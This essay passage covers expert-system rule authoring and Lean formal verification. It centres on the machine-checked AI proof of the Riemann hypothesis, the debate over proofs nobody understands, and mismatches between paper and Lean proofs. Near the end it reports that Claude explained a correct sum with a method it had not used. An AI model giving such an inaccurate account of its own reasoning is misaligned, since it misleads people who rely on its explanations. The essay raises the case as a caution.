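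Simpson and colleagues still call rule authoring the bottleneck, though their company has an obvious interest in automating this work. In their system, experts write test cases with known outcomes, and a set of rules must pass them before anyone uses it. Tests can miss errors that don't affect the chosen cases, but experts, like MYCIN's doctors, probably find cases easier to judge than rules. *interwhen* (2026) tries to reduce the checking further. Models write programs that enforce a policy, and Lean verifies the programs against a formal specification. A person then has to confirm only that the specification matches the policy and contains no conflicts.

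Language models could also reduce the cost of maintenance, probably the largest cost of expert systems. Every rule in Simpson and colleagues' system cites the clause it came from, so when the law changes, staff can find the affected rules, have a model rewrite them, and rerun the old tests. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) has a model write a short paragraph linking each traffic rule to its formal version. XCON's maintainers had no such notes and often couldn't tell what a rule was for. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) keeps a company's rules for contracts separate from the questions a language model answers about each contract, which should make the rules easier to update and test. These are good reasons to expect lower maintenance costs, but they are not measurements of those costs over years of changes like XCON's.

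The savings are greatest where the rules are already written down, as with benefits, taxes and refunds. For these, citing the clause also partly justifies the rule, since an official applying the heating policy needs to know that the city chose 75, but not necessarily why. But much of what XCON needed wasn't in any document. DEC's experts remembered many special cases only when the program got an order wrong, so a language model that had translated every manual would have missed them too.

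## Machine-checked proofs that people cannot yet follow

The heating grant depended on three rules, and an applicant could read the whole derivation in a minute. In 2026, AI systems began to prove famous theorems with derivations so long that nobody has read them in full. Every step is explicit, symbolic and correct, so these proofs are a good test of whether such reasoning is enough for people to understand a conclusion.

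### What Lean checks

Programs like Lean, which check formal proofs step by step, are called proof assistants. This short Lean proof shows that two even numbers have an even sum:

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line introduces four natural numbers and two assumptions, `ha` and `hb`, that *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*. The second line states the conclusion, and the third is the proof. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces *a* with 2*m* and *b* with 2*n*, then uses a library fact to multiply out 2(*m* + *n*). Both sides are now 2*m* + 2*n*, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the second line had ended in `2 * (m * n)`, Lean would have rejected the proof.

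A small part of Lean called the kernel does the final checking, so nobody has to trust the person or language model that wrote the proof. But Lean cannot check whether the theorem's statement expresses what its author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers if *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean refers to all natural numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That version is therefore false, but Lean still compiles it. Nobody could prove it, so someone would eventually notice the mistake, but a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove might go unnoticed.

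Some statements take much longer to check. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, lacks many of the definitions needed to state the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. When the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the theorem, the definitions alone took about 5,600 lines. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's system could prove it.

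A Lean file may also prove something other than its paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these 290 did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

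The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …

when the real part of the complex number *s* is greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to other values of *s*. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has real part ½. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

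On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, along with a generalised version for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function. He published no paper, only a four-page note that did not contain the proof and a Lean library of 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Reading it at a line a minute would take about 145 working years. Only one of the files contained comments. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics surrounding the argument.

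Mathematicians nevertheless accepted the theorem within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof by four criteria, which Buzzard had set out eight days before the release:

1. **The formal statement is correct.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. **The library compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
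3. **The code proves that statement.** A large library could redefine a term so that a theorem only looked like the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. They all worked on an exported copy, which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

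In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein reports a further check of the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on. The check found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

A person therefore has to read only about twenty lines to know what the machines have verified. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains them clause by clause. One clause in Mathlib's version excludes *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there, about −0.977. An early draft left out the exclusion. If the assigned value had been 0, that draft would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Because the value is not 0, the exclusion makes no difference, but only someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean's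 conventions would think to check.

### Shortening the proof

Volunteers first tried to trim the library automatically. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that deleting everything the final theorems did not use would have removed only about 8 percent of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument itself took up 6.6 percent of the library. Most of the rest was tools for that argument, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean.

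On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions. One is as short as they could make it, at about 76,000 lines. The other has about 300,000 lines, with a clearer structure and extensive notes for human readers. The short edition passed the checks Rubinstein ran on it. A specialist reading one line a minute could realistically finish the short edition in about eight months of full-time work.

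### Explaining the argument

Other people have tried to describe the proof in ordinary mathematical language. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide that links 107 parts of the argument to the Lean code, divides it into three stages:

1. **Arithmetic.** The proof considers a weighted sum over primes, minus its expected value. It shows that certain combinations of such sums stay below *x*^(1/2 + 9*ε*), where *ε* can be as small as desired, for every *x* in ranges from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), with *Y* as large as one likes.
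2. **Analysis.** A zero with real part above ½ would affect these sums in a way that the bound rules out, so there is no such zero.
3. **Reflection.** The remaining zeros come in pairs on either side of the line, so a zero with real part 0.3 would require another with real part 0.7. The second stage has ruled that out, so every one of these zeros has real part ½.

The last two stages use methods that number theorists know well. The first stage is harder and relies on chains of theta lifts, a technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. A chain has about √*x* links, or about a thousand when *x* is a million.

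Rubinstein's guide to the proof also leaves most of the first stage unproved. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, and the draft of 22 November is 265 pages long. It covers only the original Riemann hypothesis, which it derives from one main inequality and two other estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Readers can therefore follow the structure of the argument but must rely on the Lean code for the hardest parts.

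Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation, posted on 2 December, but it also leaves a crucial arithmetic bound unproved. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of mathematical checking, mentions a fuller account in which AI agents went through the short edition unit by unit, but no human had refereed it. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also addresses the generalised theorem. Specialists can referee a complete text, though they will need time.

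Other maps show what the proof contains without explaining why it works. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* draws each of the 175,187 files as a rectangle and colours it by its area of mathematics. The program that assigns the areas agrees with a language model's reading only about half the time. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador traces the argument's jumps between fields and compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search Deep Blue used to win at chess.

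Mathematicians want more than a certificate that a proof is correct. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear a talk about the proof.

### Does a proof have to be understood?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something mathematicians can understand and share. Such a proof gives them grounds to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since they can in principle check it themselves, and it contains ideas they can use on other problems. A formal proof that only a machine can follow provides neither those grounds nor those ideas.

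Benjamin Friedman raises a related objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers doing so basically an appeal to authority. He adds that mathematicians learn by trying to refute a claim. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will soon see why it can't. Someone who already has a certificate that this is impossible has no need to try, and so misses the insight.

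The complaint about authority is weaker than it looks. As De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, mathematicians already rely on each other for results outside their own specialities, and published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the checks on the Riemann proof, and dozens of people compiled it within a day. Those repeated checks are better evidence for the theorem than favourable reports from two or three referees.

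The contrary view is that the theorem is established and understanding it is a separate good. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, treats the hypothesis as proved and calls the event perhaps the most momentous in the history of modern mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities likewise certified the proof, then looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) notes that the proof was certified before there was a complete version that people could read.

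The two positions disagree partly about the word "proof", but they also value different uses of a proof. "Empty triumph" is too harsh, because a proof can be useful even if nobody can follow it. Many published theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a machine-checked proof of the hypothesis would let mathematicians drop that condition without understanding why it holds. The argument from accountability had the same limit, since people most need reasons for a conclusion when they cannot check it any other way.

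De Toffoli and Duede are right, however, that something important is missing. The Lean communities expect to find new ideas in the proof, while Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Both could be right, but no checker can identify what is new in the argument, so that will take people who understand it.

### Proofs and computer programs

In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) regards the complaint that AI proofs lack insight as another case of people raising the standard after a machine has met it. He also suggests how to make the proofs easier to understand, drawing on his doctoral research in the 1980s into how people understand computer programs. His software looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each one with a reference to a library. He hoped the rewritten program would be shorter and easier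 to understand, because it would use terms a programmer already knew.

Letovsky similarly proposes judging proofs by their length once a shared library supplies the common definitions and theorems. If the same 50-line argument appears 200 times, writing it once as a lemma and citing it each time reduces 10,000 lines to about 250. Mathematicians do this constantly, and an AI system that doesn't will write proofs that are longer and harder to follow than necessary.

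Sernau's team made the Riemann proof over 200 times shorter, which suggests that most of the original length had little to do with the difficulty of the theorem. But the edition meant for people is about four times as long as the shortest one. Past a certain point, cutting lines makes a proof harder to read, because readers need to know where the argument is going and the reason for each step. MYCIN's rules were also compact and correct but left out the strategy that would have helped a student understand them.

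### Twenty minutes on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to show that they understand their own results. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers found that AI had made it much easier to write papers about important problems without understanding them, and they worried that authors who did this would be unable to answer basic questions after a talk. For the 2027 meeting, authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each author may appear on at most five.

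Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The rule makes understanding a separate requirement from correctness, and Alpöge's release would have failed it because it had neither a paper nor a video. The rule is a weak test, though, because authors can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. Reviewers also don't have to watch the videos. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would total almost 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99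 members of the programme committee. A ten-minute live interview would probably reveal more, but would be harder to organise.

### Two different proofs of one theorem

When an AI system supplies both a formal proof and a readable one, people may assume that the formal proof guarantees the readable one. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It showed that a smooth flow can blow up, meaning it stops being smooth after a finite time. The release included a paper in English and Lean code described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

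Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they contain different arguments. One lemma concerns the solution *φ* of an equation *Nφ* = *F*, where *N* is a combination of derivatives. It limits the size of *φ* and its first *m* derivatives:

- **Paper:** size of *φ* up to derivative *m* ≤ constant × size of *F* up to derivative *m* + 4
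- **Lean:** size of *φ* up to derivative *m* ≤ constant × size of *F* up to derivative *m* + 5

The Lean version is weaker because its method needs information about one more derivative of *F*. Both methods add up infinitely many terms, one for each point of a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink like the cube of the distance from the centre in the paper and like the fourth power in the Lean code. Both rates are fast enough to make the sum finite, so both methods can work.

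Elsewhere, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using only the local size of the difference between two flows. The Lean code also uses how steeply that difference varies, and reaches its bound through different inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean code proves the theorem without verifying the argument that people will read in the paper.

Mismatches like these arise naturally from how AI systems translate proofs into Lean. The system drafts a formal proof using the English one as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. No step checks whether the formal proof still follows the English reasoning. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it equals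 −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the false proof was sound.

Translating the Lean code back into English does not solve the problem, because somebody must then check that the new text matches the code. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will stop, which no program can always do. Because this result concerns the worst possible texts, it rules out a method that always works, but a specialist can still compare a particular lemma with its formal version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

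*Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, accepts their finding and proposes making the comparison easier. Each concept in the text would have one formal definition with the same name, and each lemma or step would have its own entry in the code. Readers could then compare the text with the code piece by piece. The text would have to be longer and more detailed than mathematicians usually write, and people would still have to judge whether each piece of text meant the same thing as its code.

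The same caution applies to any explanation that an AI system writes after the fact, even when its conclusion is certain. Claude got a sum right but explained it by saying it had carried the one, a method it had not used. Likewise, Lean's acceptance of the Riemann proof is not evidence that any sentence is correct in a guide that a language model helped to write. Mathematicians will have to referee the guide separately.

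A readable proof that passes, though, is valuable even if it doesn't match the Lean code, because any correct proof shows why the theorem is true. By contrast, a letter that gives the loan applicant good reasons for refusing her loan still misinforms her if the lender's model refused it for another reason.
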